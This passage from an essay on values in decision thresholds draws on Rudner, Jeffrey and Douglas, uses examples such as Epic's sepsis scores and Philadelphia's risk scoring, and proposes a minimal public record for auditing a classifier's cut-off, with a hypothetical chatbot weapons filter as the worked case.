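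A better objection to his division of labour is that values influence a model before it reports any probability. Heather Douglas made this case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) about research on dioxin, where scientists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat tissue showed cancer. Someone similarly has to decide which patients count as having sepsis, or whether "high risk" includes robbery. Philadelphia's department chose its definition of "high risk" partly to keep the group small enough to supervise. A user who later picks a cut-off can't undo such choices.

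Jeffrey's approach also requires reliable probabilities and someone with time to use them. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that they aren't absolute probabilities, and in 2021 Wong and colleagues found the original version poorly calibrated. A hospital has to study its own patients before it can choose a sensible cut-off for such scores. In Tempe, the software left the decision to an operator who had about a second to make it.

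Jeffrey's advice therefore suits a developer who can supply calibrated probabilities and error rates at many cut-offs, but not a system that acts by itself, such as a content filter or an automatic brake. Somebody has to choose that system's cut-off, and Rudner's argument applies to whoever does.

### The minimum record

An outsider needs very little information to calculate R. The essential part is a random sample of marginal cases from real use, with the number of positives and negatives in it. The other entries explain what the resulting number refers to:

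| Entry | Hypothetical example for a chatbot filter |
|---|---|
| What counts as a positive case, and the unit of decision | A request that would help someone build a weapon, counted once per request |
| What happens after a flag | The user gets a refusal, and no person reviews it |
| Period, and any changes to the cut-off | 1 to 31 March, no changes |
| Marginal cases sampled at random, from equal distances on both sides of the cut-off | 1,000 |
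| Positives among them, and how people labelled them | 12, by two reviewers who saw neither scores nor decisions |
| Who chose the cut-off, with what ratio in mind and under what limits | The safety team, aiming for 100, with no limit on the number of flags |

The sample contains 988 harmless requests and 12 harmful ones, so R is about 82, with a 95% interval from 47 to 144. The safety team's target of 100 falls within that interval. If the interval had been 5 to 15, outsiders could have asked why the filter let through requests that it should have blocked under the team's own ratio.

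An operator that can't label marginal cases could publish all four outcome counts from real traffic at the cut-off in use and at one nearby cut-off on each side. Epic's customers could do this with the records they already use for local validation. Philadelphia's figures covered only the cut-off in use and were consistent with any cost ratio from 14.9 to 155. Counts at two neighbouring cut-offs would have narrowed that range considerably.

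For rules like Uber's delay, the equivalent record is a log of how often the rule applied, how often the hazard was real, and how the outcome would have differed without the rule. The last has to come from simulation, so the record should include the simulation's assumptions.

Operators who worry that publishing a cut-off would help people evade it can leave it out of the record. Readers can calculate R from just the two counts from the marginal sample, and an attacker can't learn from those counts which requests will get through.
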